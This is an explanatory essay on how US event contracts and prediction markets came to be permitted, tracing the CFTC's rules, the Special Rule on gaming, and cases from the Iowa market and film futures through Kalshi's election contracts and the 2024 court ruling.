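# What the approval of event contracts in the United States shows about regulating novel technology

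## What is an event contract, and who decides whether Americans may trade one?

An event contract is a financial contract that pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event occurs and nothing if it does not. The event can be an election result, a week of heavy rain, a film award or the winner of a football game. The exchanges where people trade these contracts are called prediction markets. In the United States, a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates these exchanges, and for decades it kept most election and sports contracts off them. Between 2024 and 2026, a court overturned the agency's ban on election contracts, exchanges listed sports contracts by certifying for themselves that the contracts were legal, and the CFTC wrote rules that allow most of them.

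The market grew very fast over the same period. Trading on federally registered prediction markets passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the proposal that led to the new rules. Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, reported a Macquarie analyst's estimate that consumers traded a record $30.8 billion in November 2026 alone. Lawmakers are now debating whether the most capable AI systems should need a licence, and event contracts are a recent case in which the power to permit a novel product passed from a regulator to a court and then, in large part, to the sellers.

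### What a 60-cent contract pays

An event contract might be on whether a given party will control the House of Representatives on a stated date. A Yes pays one dollar if the party has control on that date, and a No pays one dollar if it does not. Someone who buys a Yes at 60 cents gains 40 cents if the party has control and loses the 60 cents if it does not.

Another trader, who expects the party to fall short, pays 40 cents for the No. The two payments add up to the dollar that one of them will collect. A clearinghouse, an intermediary between the two traders, holds the money and makes sure the winner is paid. The opposing trader may be a member of the public or a professional firm that continually quotes prices, and the Yes buyer normally never learns which. The Yes buyer can also sell before the date. If news lifts the price to 75 cents, selling brings a profit of 15 cents.

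The price also serves as a forecast. If the true chance of a Yes is *p*, the contract is worth *p* dollars on average. When a Yes costs 60 cents, it is therefore a good purchase only for someone who puts the chance above 60 percent, and a No only for someone who puts it below. Trading moves the price until demand for the two sides balances. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that in liquid markets people commonly take a 60-cent price to mean a 60 percent chance. Liquid markets have enough trading that a single order hardly moves the price. In a thin market, a 60-cent price may reflect one person's opinion.

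Fees make the price a slightly less precise forecast. If the exchange charges each side two cents, the Yes buyer pays 62 cents and comes out ahead on average only if the chance of a Yes is above 62 percent. The No buyer pays 42 cents and comes out ahead on average only if that chance is below 58 percent. Anyone whose estimate falls between 58 and 62 percent therefore has no reason to trade. Together, the two buyers pay $1.04 for contracts that pay out $1, so traders as a group lose four cents whatever the outcome.

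The CFTC stresses that in legal sports gambling the gaming company typically sets and adjusts the odds, whereas on an exchange traders' orders determine the price. On an evenly matched game, an American bookmaker commonly requires a $110 stake to win $100. That is like charging 52.4 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a given team wins, or about $1.05 for contracts on both teams. The extra five cents is the bookmaker's margin. Unlike an exchange that only collects fees, the bookmaker pays winners with its own money, so it has a reason to offer worse odds to customers who win too often, or to turn them away.

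This difference is more about who sets the price and who profits when a customer loses than about what the customer is doing. A fan who pays 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if their team wins has the same money at risk, on the same game, for the same payoff as a fan who bets 60 cents at matching odds. Most of the legal trouble over sports contracts arises because they can accurately be described as both trades and bets.

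### The agency, the exchange and the states

The CFTC, a commodities regulator, has a say over contracts on elections and football because it administers the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal statute on derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else. A standard example is a wheat future, a contract to deliver wheat at a set price on a set date. An airline might buy a future on jet fuel to fix its costs, and a speculator might trade the same future for profit.

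The Act covers far more than wheat and fuel. The CFTC notes that the statute's definition of "commodity" includes practically all goods, services, rights and interests, with exceptions for onions and box-office receipts. In 2010 Congress also wrote a broad definition of "swap", a class of derivative that includes contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The CFTC maintains that event contracts can fit this definition. Almost anything that enough people want to trade on has some commercial consequence, so on a literal reading the definition has almost no limits and might include an ordinary casino bet. The agency has since narrowed it by regulation, with an exclusion for licensed sportsbooks and casinos that came into force on 19 October 2026, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks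 Takes Effect*.

Members of the public may trade futures and swaps only on an exchange licensed by the CFTC, which the law calls a "designated contract market". A licensed exchange may list only contracts that traders cannot readily manipulate, and it must enforce the contracts' terms and monitor trading for signs of manipulation.

Congress gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures on these exchanges in 1974 and over swaps in 2010. The agency takes the phrase to mean that no state may regulate trading on a licensed exchange, even under its gambling laws. States otherwise regulate most gambling, and each decides whether to allow sports betting and which bookmakers may offer it. The CFTC's reading has some historical support. States spent decades trying to apply gambling laws to futures trading, and Congress created the agency in 1974 partly to replace that patchwork of state laws,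 which one senator thought threatened "total chaos".

The CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction covers only futures and swaps. If a sports contract is neither, state law applies to it as it would to any other bet. Federal appeals courts split on this question in 2026. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi, the largest American prediction market, while the Ninth Circuit, according to Sieroty, held that Kalshi's sports contracts are wagers and not swaps.

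### Who has to prove what

Anyone who wants to run a market needs a licence from the CFTC. The applicant must show once, for the exchange as a whole, that it meets the criteria in the Act, and it cannot open to the public until the agency agrees. The rules on which contracts the exchange may then sell are separate, and they have taken two very different forms.

Until 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval before it could offer a new futures contract, and had to show that trading in it would not be "contrary to the public interest". The agency read an economic purpose test into those words, which a contract passed if one could reasonably expect people to use it for hedging (offsetting a risk they already carry) or for setting prices "on more than an occasional basis". If the agency was not persuaded or did not act, the contract stayed off the market.

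Since 2000, an exchange has been able to self-certify a contract instead, by filing a statement with the CFTC that the contract complies with the Act and the agency's regulations. Trading may start as early as the business day after the CFTC receives the filing, even if no official has formed a view of the contract.

The exchange must assess a contract and vouch for it, so the CFTC describes the burden as the exchange's. In a dispute, however, the burden falls mostly on the agency, because a contract that is already trading continues to trade until the agency acts. The CFTC can suspend a listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or seeks to change the contract's terms, and it can bring an enforcement action, but it calls its authority to prohibit self-certified contracts by such means "limited". An agency that is short of staff, unsure of its legal ground or friendly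 to the industry therefore lets a contract through by doing nothing, whereas under prior approval the same inaction would have kept it out. The volume of filings makes inaction more likely. The Congressional Research Service reports that exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025.

An exchange can still ask the CFTC to approve a contract in advance, but it no longer has to prove its case. Under the Act, as FindLaw prints it, the CFTC "shall approve" a new contract unless it finds that the contract would violate the Act or the regulations.

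A reasonable argument for putting the burden of proof on the regulator dates from 1976. A CFTC advisory committee concluded that year that a successful new contract can bring large benefits, that an unsuccessful one generally goes untraded, and that requiring proof of economic purpose would hamper innovation. The committee had ordinary futures in mind, for which failure does little harm and popularity is a sign of usefulness. The argument is weaker for a product that critics think is harmful precisely because it is popular, as many of them think of sports betting.

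### The Special Rule

Congress added a veto specifically for event contracts in 2010, as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis. Lawyers call it the Special Rule, after its heading, "Special rule for review and approval of event contracts and swaps contracts". The heading is misleading because the part on event contracts contains a power to refuse them but no procedure for approving them.

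In plain words, the CFTC may stop exchanges from listing an event contract if the contract involves one of a short list of activities and the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The enumerated activities are:

- anything unlawful under federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming

The CFTC can add "other similar activity" by regulation. Once it finds against a contract, no exchange it supervises may list that contract.

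Under the Special Rule, the CFTC "may determine" that a contract on an enumerated activity, such as war, is against the public interest. The statute forbids the contract only if the agency makes that finding, and the agency is free to decide the other way. Rule 40.11, the regulation the CFTC wrote in 2011 to put the Special Rule into practice, on its face banned contracts on the enumerated activities outright. Yet when the agency refused contracts, it still made a separate finding on the public interest, and the law firm Proskauer describes the rule's application as discretionary and case by case. For fifteen years, then, an exchange could reach different answers about whether a sports contract was legal, depending on whether it consulted the statute, the regulation or the agency's conduct.

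In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC said it can veto a contract only if the contract is an event contract of the kind the provision covers, involves an enumerated activity, and is contrary to the public interest.

The House contract is plainly an event contract, but the CFTC and a federal court disagreed about whether it involves gaming. In 2023 the CFTC said it does, because buying one means staking money on an outcome. The following year the court said it does not, because the underlying event is an election and an election is not a game. On the court's reading, the public interest does not need to be considered. The CFTC's 2026 proposal counted sport as gaming, so whether a contract on the Super Bowl is allowed depends on the public interest. The agency now expects to find little wrong on that score with most contracts on the result of a game.

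Much therefore depends on the meaning of "involve" and "gaming", neither of which Congress defined in the provision. In 2011 the CFTC declined to define gaming, saying the term "is not susceptible to easy definition". One clause of the provision also refers to a section of the Commodity Exchange Act that does not exist, which the agency attributes to a typographical or drafting error.

### Four acts that people call approval

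When people say the United States has "approved" prediction markets, election contracts, or betting on sport through an exchange, they may mean any of several acts by different people, which settle different questions.

The CFTC first licensed a prediction market, a company called HedgeStreet, in February 2004. The licence allowed HedgeStreet to operate an exchange, but it did not mean the CFTC had approved every contract the exchange might later list.

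A court can overturn a ban on an event contract without anyone having approved the contract. In 2024 the federal district court in Washington held that the CFTC had exceeded its authority when it barred Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The decision depended on the meaning of the word "involve" in the statute, and the court did not have to consider whether trading on elections is good for the public.

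An exchange can also list a contract without official approval if nobody stops it. In January 2025 the CFTC opened a review of two sports contracts that an exchange had self-certified. The exchange refused to suspend trading during the review, and the agency never barred the contracts.

A rule is the most general of these acts. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on contracts that involve the enumerated activities (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). It replaces the blanket prohibition in Rule 40.11 and, in Sieroty's summary, allows most sports contracts from 60 days after its publication in the *Federal Register*. The CFTC approved the rule, not any particular contract, and an exchange can still bring each new contract to market on its own certification.

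## What did the CFTC allow and refuse before 2023?

From its creation in 1974 to the end of 2022, the CFTC formally prohibited event contracts once, in 2012, when it stopped an exchange from offering contracts on that year's federal elections. It let two university markets run without a licence, approved contracts on film receipts that Congress then banned, and pursued operators that served Americans without permission. The answer an applicant got depended a good deal on how it asked, and the CFTC never decided whether trading on events was harmful in itself.

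### An approval test that nobody failed

The economic purpose test began as a compromise. When Congress wrote the 1974 law that created the CFTC, the House wanted exchanges to show that businesses could use each new contract to hedge or discover prices, while the Senate wanted them to show only that trading would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress enacted the Senate's wording, but the committee that reconciled the two bills wrote in its report that this wording included the House's idea. The test therefore rested on a committee report and the agency's guidelines, and the statute did not mention it.

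Some unusual products passed the economic purpose test. The CFTC approved futures on a stock index in 1982, on consumer prices in 1985, on catastrophe insurance in 1992 and on temperatures in Atlanta in 1999. In its 2026 proposal, the CFTC concluded that it had never prohibited a futures contract for lacking an economic purpose.

That record is weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because the agency cited it while arguing that the test should not return, and a count of refusals leaves out any contracts that exchanges didn't file because they expected a refusal. Exchanges found the process a burden. At a House hearing in 1982, the Minneapolis Grain Exchange's witness called it "very costly and time consuming", and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange wanted the marketplace to decide whether a contract was useful. The approvals that the CFTC lists from those years include no election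 or football contracts.

Congress repealed the public interest requirement in 2000, in the same Act that introduced self-certification. The agency's general counsel told the House that staff could still check a filing and ask the exchange for changes (Berkovitz, 2010, *Written Testimony of Dan M. Berkovitz*). But they no longer routinely asked what purpose a contract served.

### A university, a licence and an Irish website

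The University of Iowa began running a small real-money market on elections in 1988. CFTC staff gave it a no-action letter in February 1992 and a broader one in June 1993. In a no-action letter, staff state that they will not recommend enforcement as long as the recipient meets certain conditions, but they do not declare the activity legal.

The Iowa letters covered contracts on politics and economic indicators, in a not-for-profit market that faculty ran for research and teaching. Staff limited how many people could trade at once and how much each could risk. *US Prediction Markets* (James, 2026), a trade-press timeline, puts the risk limit at $500 per market. The Iowa market has operated for more than thirty years under staff forbearance, without any CFTC ruling that its election contracts are lawful.

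HedgeStreet, a commercial exchange licensed in 2004, kept its licence when it became the North American Derivatives Exchange, or Nadex, in 2009. The CFTC refused its election contracts in 2012. The cryptocurrency company Crypto.com bought the exchange in 2022, and it listed Super Bowl contracts in December 2024.

Intrade, an Irish website popular for its election markets, had neither a letter nor a licence. In 2005 the CFTC prohibited a company behind it from accepting orders from US residents, and according to James the agency turned down Intrade's request for a licence. The CFTC sued in November 2012, and Intrade closed its American accounts in March 2013. In July 2015 a federal judge ruled that the contracts were commodity options within the CFTC's jurisdiction and that the company had violated the 2005 order (Powell 2015, *Event Prediction Contracts Were ‘Commodity Options’ Within CFTC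 Jurisdiction*).

### The 2008 request for comment

Since 2005 other would-be operators had been asking CFTC staff what they were allowed to offer. In May 2008 the CFTC sought public comment on the question in its *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts*. The agency described event contracts as "information aggregation vehicles", which generally had no necessary connection to market prices or to broad measures of the economy. It asked what public interest these contracts serve if people trade them mainly to pool what they know and seldom to manage commercial risk.

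It received 31 comments, including letters from HedgeStreet, Intrade, the swap dealers' trade association and the economist Vernon Smith. The CFTC did not issue a rule, so two years later the commissioners had to vote on a new kind of event contract without a policy to apply.

### Film futures

Two companies wanted to sell contracts on cinema ticket sales. Cantor Futures Exchange, a subsidiary of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, applied for a licence in November 2008, and a smaller company called Media Derivatives applied in September 2009. The CFTC licensed both in April 2010 but made them give up self-certification for media contracts. When it announced the first licence, the CFTC (2010) said it had imposed this condition because the product was novel.

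The condition nominally restored prior approval, but the CFTC now had the burden of proof and a deadline. Shilts (2010), in *Statement of Richard Shilts, Director, Division of Market Oversight*, told the commissioners that the contract would be deemed approved under the agency's regulations if they took no action within 90 days.

Media Derivatives proposed two contracts on the opening-weekend receipts of the film *Takers*. One was a binary option that paid $5,000 if receipts reached a stated level and nothing otherwise. The other was a future whose value moved by $50 for each $1 million of receipts, within a band $100 million wide. If the band ran from $200 million to $300 million, someone who bought at $250 million could gain or lose at most $2,500. Cantor's contract was worth one dollar for each $1 million that *The Expendables* took in over its first four weeks.

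The film studios opposed the contracts in detail in the record of the House Committee on Agriculture's *Hearing to Review Proposals to Establish Exchanges Trading "Movie Futures"* (2010), although they looked like the natural customers because they lose money when a film fails. They argued that a studio selling futures on its own film would be publicly betting on a flop, which would damage its relations with actors, directors and financiers and might breach agreements not to disparage the work. Studios already spread their risk by sharing costs with partners and making a mixture of films. Nobody loses money when a film succeeds, so nobody had a commercial reason to buy the futures.

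The studios also pointed out that a handful of insiders set the marketing budget, the release date and the number of screens. The exchanges had responded with rules against trading on inside information, but the studios said those rules would shut out the only people with anything to hedge. The studios also feared that a low price might scare off cinemas and investors and so help cause the failure that traders expected, and that a thief could steal an unreleased film, bet against it and post it online.

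Directors, stage employees, theatre owners and independent producers joined the opposition, but Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, wrote to the subcommittee that the contracts would bring new sources of finance into film-making, according to All About Jazz's *Furious exchange on futures trading*. Several legislators were sceptical, including Collin Peterson, who chaired the full committee and thought that selling futures on films as if they were wheat might be "a stretch too far".

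On 14 June 2010 the commissioners approved the *Takers* contracts by three votes to two (Popper and Fritz, 2010, *Federal regulators approve investment vehicle to allow box-office futures trading*). According to *Movie futures decision splits the CFTC*, in the derivatives trade publication FOW, the majority reasoned that American exchanges already listed more than 500 contracts on intangible things such as inflation, snowfall and company earnings, and that box-office receipts were "little different". An independent company, Rentrak, collected the figures and had a strong incentive to report them accurately. To deal with insiders, the CFTC required anyone who held 1,000 or more contracts and controlled a film's budget, release date or screen count to tell the exchange about those decisions.

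The majority also considered whether the contracts could be used for hedging, although the law no longer required it to. Outside investors had put an estimated $14 billion into films since 2004, and some might want protection against losses even if the studios did not. This was a fair reply to the studios, whose evidence was mostly about their own habits.

The dissenters had a better argument on what counts as a commodity. The majority conceded that box-office revenue was not a right and did not fit the ordinary meaning of an "interest", yet accepted it as an interest because earlier contracts had not fitted that meaning either. Commissioner Jill Sommers thought this went too far. Chilton (2010) warned in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton on MDEX Application* that the same reasoning would allow "death pools or terrorism contracts". The only limit the majority identified that would have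 kept them out was the requirement that a contract not be easy to manipulate.

Two weeks later the CFTC approved the contract on *The Expendables*. By then the studios' trade association had lobbied the Senate for a ban on box-office futures, and Senator Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the Agriculture Committee, had added one to her derivatives bill on the day the CFTC licensed Media Derivatives. The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on 21 July 2010, removed box-office receipts from the definition of a commodity and prohibited futures on them, and no one ever traded either film's contracts.

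In 2026 the CFTC argued that the ban proved it right, because Congress would not have needed to exclude receipts from the definition unless it already covered them. That may be a sound reading of the definition. But Congress also overruled the agency's decision within weeks, at the request of an industry that had failed to persuade the agency.

### How the Special Rule came about

The Special Rule is part of the same Act, and Congress left almost no explanation of it. It was absent from the Senate's draft of 15 April 2010 and appeared two weeks later in a substitute text from Lincoln and Senator Christopher Dodd. The worry about war and assassination had a precedent in 2003, when the Pentagon dropped a planned market on political events in the Middle East after senators objected to people betting on violence.

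According to the CFTC, the only discussion of the provision in the legislative record is a short exchange on the Senate floor on 15 July between Lincoln and Senator Dianne Feinstein. Feinstein said that since 2000 traders had bet billions of dollars on derivatives that served "no commercial purpose at all". She wanted the CFTC to be able to treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly to speculate. Lincoln, who had written the provision, described it as a way to stop people profiting from devastating events or gambling through futures markets. She said contracts on events such as the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament "would be used solely for gambling". By 2026, however, she saw commercial value in Super Bowl contracts.

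In 2012, and again in its 2023 order against Kalshi, the CFTC read this exchange as showing that Congress wanted to bring back the economic purpose test for event contracts. Its 2026 proposal rejects that reading. The agency now argues that Senator Feinstein was talking about the derivatives behind the financial crisis, and Senator Lincoln about products that did not yet exist. Courts give little weight to floor speeches, and Congress knew about the old test but left it out of the statute.

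The newer reading fits the statute's words better, but the older one was reasonable. The Special Rule lets the CFTC stop contracts that are "contrary to the public interest", and from 1974 to 2000 the agency had applied the economic purpose test under that same phrase, though the phrase doesn't mention the test. Either way, sports contracts were foreseen. The senator who wrote the provision described them on the Senate floor and thought the agency should prevent them, and Congress then passed a law that left the decision to the agency.

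### The 2011 regulation and the word "gaming"

The CFTC adopted Rule 40.11, with its blanket ban on contracts involving the enumerated activities, in July 2011. The rule's wording was also broader than that of the statute's Special Rule, which covers contracts that "involve" an enumerated activity. Rule 40.11 covered any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one. When the agency adopted the regulation, it did not discuss what the public interest standard meant.

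The regulation also let the CFTC open a 90-day review of any contract that might involve an enumerated activity. The CFTC had to issue an order within the 90 days unless the exchange agreed to more time. During the review, it had to ask the exchange to suspend the contract but could not require the exchange to do so.

One commenter asked the CFTC to define gaming. The agency agreed that a definition would help, noted that it had raised the issue in 2008, and said it might write a further rule. It did not propose one until 2024, and it withdrew that proposal in 2026. Meanwhile, an exchange that wanted to know whether a contract on an election counted as gaming could find out only by filing one.

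### Nadex and the elections of 2012

On 19 December 2011, Nadex self-certified fourteen contracts on the 2012 elections, four on which party would control the House and the Senate and ten on who would win the presidency. The CFTC opened a review on 3 January 2012, asked Nadex to suspend the contracts and invited comments. On 2 April the CFTC (2012) prohibited them, finding that they involved gaming and were contrary to the public interest.

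In the order, the CFTC equated gaming with gambling. It reasoned that people gamble on elections and that buying one of these contracts was much the same. To judge whether the contracts were in the public interest, it applied the economic purpose test, which it believed Congress had revived. It found that nobody could predict the specific economic effects of an election well enough to hedge against them, and that the contracts did not help anyone set a price. It also said that trading might harm the integrity of elections.

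Nadex had argued that its contracts would let people take a position on what an election meant for tax policy, among other things. According to Treasury & Risk's *CFTC Bars Election Derivatives* (2012), it also pointed out that Americans could already trade on elections at Iowa. The comparison was awkward for the agency because the order's main argument, that a stake on an election is gambling, applies equally to $500 and $500,000. Iowa's small stakes do matter to the concern that trading threatens elections, since any such threat presumably grows with the money involved.

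In its 2026 proposal, the CFTC said the order's reasoning was incorrect because it relied on the Senate exchange to revive the old test.

### A second academic market

In 2014 Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked for a no-action letter like Iowa's for PredictIt, a small, not-for-profit, educational market. CFTC staff issued the letter on 29 October, two and a half years after the Nadex order, and the market opened within a week. The letter limited PredictIt to politics and economic indicators and excluded war, terrorism and assassination. According to James, each market could have at most 5,000 traders, each putting in no more than $850. PredictIt, an unlicensed website, could now take money from Americans on elections, while Nadex, a licensed exchange with far more extensive duties to police trading, could not.

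### Kalshi, ErisX and Polymarket

In November 2020 the CFTC licensed Kalshi, which two former Goldman Sachs employees had founded in 2018.

The following month another licensed exchange, ErisX, raised the question of whether contracts on sport counted as "gaming". It self-certified contracts on the winner, the winning margin and the total points scored in National Football League games, matching the standard bets at a bookmaker. ErisX proposed to limit trading to institutions with a commercial stake in the games, mainly licensed bookmakers that had taken too many bets on one side. It also argued that stadium owners and vendors could use the contracts to insure themselves against a team's bad season.

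On 23 December 2020 the CFTC opened a 90-day review of ErisX's football contracts, noting that they might involve gaming or unlawful activity. ErisX withdrew them on 22 March 2021, one day before the deadline, so the CFTC did not rule on whether a football contract is gaming or whether bookmakers' hedging would justify one. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who thought the CFTC should have permitted the contracts, then disclosed that staff had drafted an order to prohibit them. The sports contracts that reached the market four years later were open to the general public, which made the case for them as hedges weaker than ErisX's.

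Polymarket had no licence. From about June 2020 it ran event markets on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and invited the public to "bet on your beliefs" about cryptocurrency prices, Covid cases and the presidential election. It had offered more than 900 markets by 3 January 2022, when the CFTC (2022) ordered it to pay $1.4 million and wind down those that did not comply with the law. The CFTC reduced the penalty because the company had cooperated.

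The CFTC charged Polymarket with selling swaps to the public without a licence. It did not rule on whether any of Polymarket's 900 questions was unsuitable for trading. Polymarket blocked American users and kept operating abroad.

### The end of PredictIt's letter

On 4 August 2022 staff withdrew PredictIt's no-action letter, saying the university had not kept to its terms. They had addressed the letter only to the university and based it on the university's description of how it would run the market. PredictIt's side sued. In July 2023, in *Clarke v. CFTC*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the withdrawal was probably unlawful because the agency had not given adequate reasons. Although staff had granted the permission informally, the court expected them to explain withdrawing it once people had come to rely on it.

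PredictIt stayed open. In July 2025 CFTC staff amended the 2014 letter so that an American not-for-profit company could take over the market, and that September PredictIt received a full exchange licence.

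## Why did the CFTC ban Kalshi's election contracts, and why did a court undo the ban?

In July 2022 Kalshi asked the CFTC to approve contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. Ten years earlier, Nadex had tried and failed to offer election contracts on a licensed exchange. Kalshi withdrew its request on 16 May 2023, before the commissioners had decided, and self-certified a revised version on 12 June. Mersinger (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Order on Certified Derivatives*, wrote that three revisions answered earlier criticisms but that the contracts were otherwise much the same. The change of procedure mattered more, because self-certification let Kalshi start trading the next business day unless the agency stepped in.

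### What Kalshi wanted to sell

Each contract paid out according to which party controlled the House or the Senate on 1 February after the election. Kalshi would determine control by the party of the Speaker of the House or the Senate's president pro tempore, who presides when the vice president is absent.

Traders had to order contracts in blocks of 5,000, so the smallest order at 60 cents a contract cost $3,000. The limit on how much traders could put in depended on their type and on whether they had shown a need to hedge. The highest limit was $100 million, compared with $850 on PredictIt. Kalshi barred candidates, members of Congress and the paid staff of campaigns, parties, political action committees and major pollsters from trading, along with their close relatives. It did not bar campaign volunteers, consultants or donors.

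On 23 June 2023 the CFTC's commissioners voted three to two to open a 90-day review. They asked Kalshi to hold the contracts back in the meantime, and Kalshi did. The agency received 1,378 public comments, more than 600 of which raised concerns about the integrity of elections. Six senators signed a joint letter against the contracts, including Dianne Feinstein, who had raised the subject on the Senate floor in 2010. On 22 September the CFTC prohibited the contracts.

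### How the CFTC connected elections to gaming

Elections are not among the Special Rule's enumerated activities, so the agency had to show that an election contract "involves" something that is. The order, the CFTC's *In the Matter of the Certification by KalshiEX LLC of Derivatives Contracts*, contains this argument:

1. "Gaming" means gambling, because several dictionaries define one word by the other.
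2. Gambling includes staking something of value on a contest between other people. The CFTC drew this from state gambling laws and from a federal law on internet gambling, which defines a bet partly as a stake on "a contest of others".
3. An election is a contest between candidates.
4. Someone who buys one of Kalshi's contracts stakes money on such contests, so the contract involves gaming.

The last step depends on a broad reading of "involve". Kalshi argued that a contract involves gaming only if the event it pays out on is gaming. The CFTC replied that Congress had used a different phrase, "based upon", in the same provision to refer to the event. The agency concluded that "involve" had to mean something broader, such as "relate closely to" or "entail", so it could consider the contract as a whole, including what people do when they trade it.

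The CFTC also argued that the Special Rule applied because the contracts involved unlawful activity. It cited statutes against betting on elections in about twenty states, and court rulings against the practice going back to 1828. The CFTC conceded that trading on a licensed exchange would not break those statutes, since federal law displaces state gambling law there. But it argued that a contract can involve an activity that states forbid even when the trade itself is legal.

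The agency then had to find the contracts contrary to the public interest. It applied the economic purpose test, as it had against Nadex, and found that control of one chamber has no "direct, predictable, or quantifiable" effect on the price of anything. The contracts are a crude form of insurance because they pay all or nothing, once every two years. For example, a solar company that would lose $1 million if a tax credit ended might buy contracts that pay $1 million if the party opposed to the credit wins the House. If that party wins but the president vetoes the repeal, the company collects $1 million without having lost anything. If the party loses and the credit ends anyway in a budget deal, the company loses both the $1 million and what it paid for the contracts.

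The CFTC also objected that the contracts might give people a financial reason to vote against their own preferences, or to publish a false poll and profit when the price moved. Traders would rely on polls, which nobody regulates, whereas traders in wheat futures can consult government crop forecasts. The agency would also have to investigate suspected manipulation. Its chairman said in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam Regarding CFTC Order to Prohibit Kalshi Political* (Behnam, 2023) that this would make the CFTC an "election cop", responsible for watching candidates, fundraising and polling, a duty Congress had never given it.

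### The commissioners' votes

Three of the five commissioners voted for the order, one voted against and one abstained. Summer Mersinger, who dissented, objected that the CFTC had gone thirteen years without writing a rule on event contracts and was now stretching the statute to make up for it. She said she was not endorsing the contracts.

One of her weaker arguments was that the contracts didn't directly concern any election, because control of the House depends on 435 separate races and on the members' later choice of a Speaker, who need not be a member. That is correct but hardly matters, since people would buy the contracts to trade on election results.

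Mersinger's point about the word "gaming" was stronger. Of the eight state laws the CFTC cited that used either "gaming" or "gambling", seven used "gambling". If Congress had wanted to cover gambling in general, it could have written that word. She also thought it was not the CFTC's role to decide whether a hedge was good enough for the people who wanted to buy it, and she repeated Nadex's earlier argument that the agency's staff let Iowa, and now PredictIt, offer similar contracts without a licence. The CFTC answered that those markets were small, academic and not for profit.

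Caroline Pham, who had voted with Mersinger against opening the review, abstained because she feared that a vote against Kalshi's political contracts might breach a court order (Pham, 2023, *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Political Event Contracts*). In May 2023 the Fifth Circuit had ordered the CFTC not to close PredictIt or deter trading in its contracts while the lawsuit over PredictIt's no-action letter continued.

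Two weeks after the ban, the law firm WilmerHale's *CFTC, Fifth Circuit Upend the Future of Prediction Markets* (2023) called the future of federally regulated political contracts "grim". Kalshi sued on 1 November.

### The broader ban of 2024

While the lawsuit was pending, the CFTC began the kind of rulemaking that Mersinger had asked for, though perhaps not with the result she wanted. Its proposed rule, published in June 2024, would have declared all contracts on the enumerated activities contrary to the public interest (CFTC, 2024), so officials would no longer have had to judge each contract on its merits.

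The proposal also defined gaming, which the agency had put off doing in 2011. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rules on Event Contracts*, gaming would have meant staking something of value on the outcome of a contest or game, on a competitor's performance, or on anything else that happened in connection with the contest or game. The examples included elections at every level in the United States and abroad, athletic games, and awards such as the Oscars, on which Kalshi already offered contracts. If the CFTC had adopted this rule, licensed exchanges could not have offered contracts on elections or sports.

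Behnam defended the proposal on much the same grounds as the 2023 order, arguing that election contracts fail to serve the economic purpose of futures markets and might interfere with the states' role in overseeing federal elections (FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Ban on Events Contracts and Gaming Derivatives*). Pham objected that the definition was so broad that exchanges would not know what they could list. She also rejected the idea of the CFTC as an election cop, pointing out that the agency oversees futures on crop yields without taking over the work of the Department of Agriculture, and that the Federal Election Commission already polices campaigns (Cleary Gottlieb's *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now*).

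Comments closed on 8 August 2024, and a month later a federal judge rejected the reading of "gaming" that the proposal relied on. The CFTC never adopted the rule.

### Judge Cobb's reading of the statute

Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the CFTC's order on 6 September 2024 and published her reasons six days later. The timing may have helped Kalshi. When the two sides first wrote their arguments, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, so Judge Cobb had to decide for herself what the statute meant. She could still have given weight to the agency's experience, but the CFTC had not asked her to.

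In *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia first considered what "gaming" means. She held that it ordinarily means playing games, or playing games for stakes. Under this definition, poker is both gaming and gambling, but not all gambling is gaming. Because an election is not a game, Kalshi's election contracts did not involve gaming. The CFTC had relied on an internet gambling law that never uses the word "gaming". It had passed over the federal law on gaming by Native American tribes, which uses the word throughout and applies it to bingo, card games, casino games and sports betting.

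She also found the CFTC's definitions too broad. Some of the state laws cited in its order define gambling as staking money on any uncertain event. That would cover every event contract, even one on snowfall, yet Congress let the agency ban contracts only on a short list of subjects. Such a definition "just cannot be right", she wrote. The CFTC told her that it meant only bets on contests, but it had never reviewed Kalshi's contracts on the Oscars, which she thought were plainly a contest.

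Judge Cobb tested the CFTC's reading of "involve" on the rest of the list. The agency had said that a contract involves an activity if trading the contract amounts to that activity. But nobody commits an act of war, terrorism or assassination by trading a contract, so for those entries the word can only describe the event the contract pays out on. A contract involves war if that event is a war or something related to war, such as an arms shipment or a troop deployment. She saw no reason to read the word differently for gaming and unlawful activity.

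That also settled the argument based on state bans on election betting. On her reading, the Special Rule's entry for unlawful activity covers contracts on events that relate to something illegal, such as whether a bank robbery will take place. The House contract pays out on which party controls the House, and it is not illegal for a party to control the House. If the illegality of the bet itself were enough, every event contract would be reviewable, because laws like New York's treat a stake on any future event beyond the bettor's control as gambling. The CFTC would then have regained the general review of new contracts that Congress took away in 2000.

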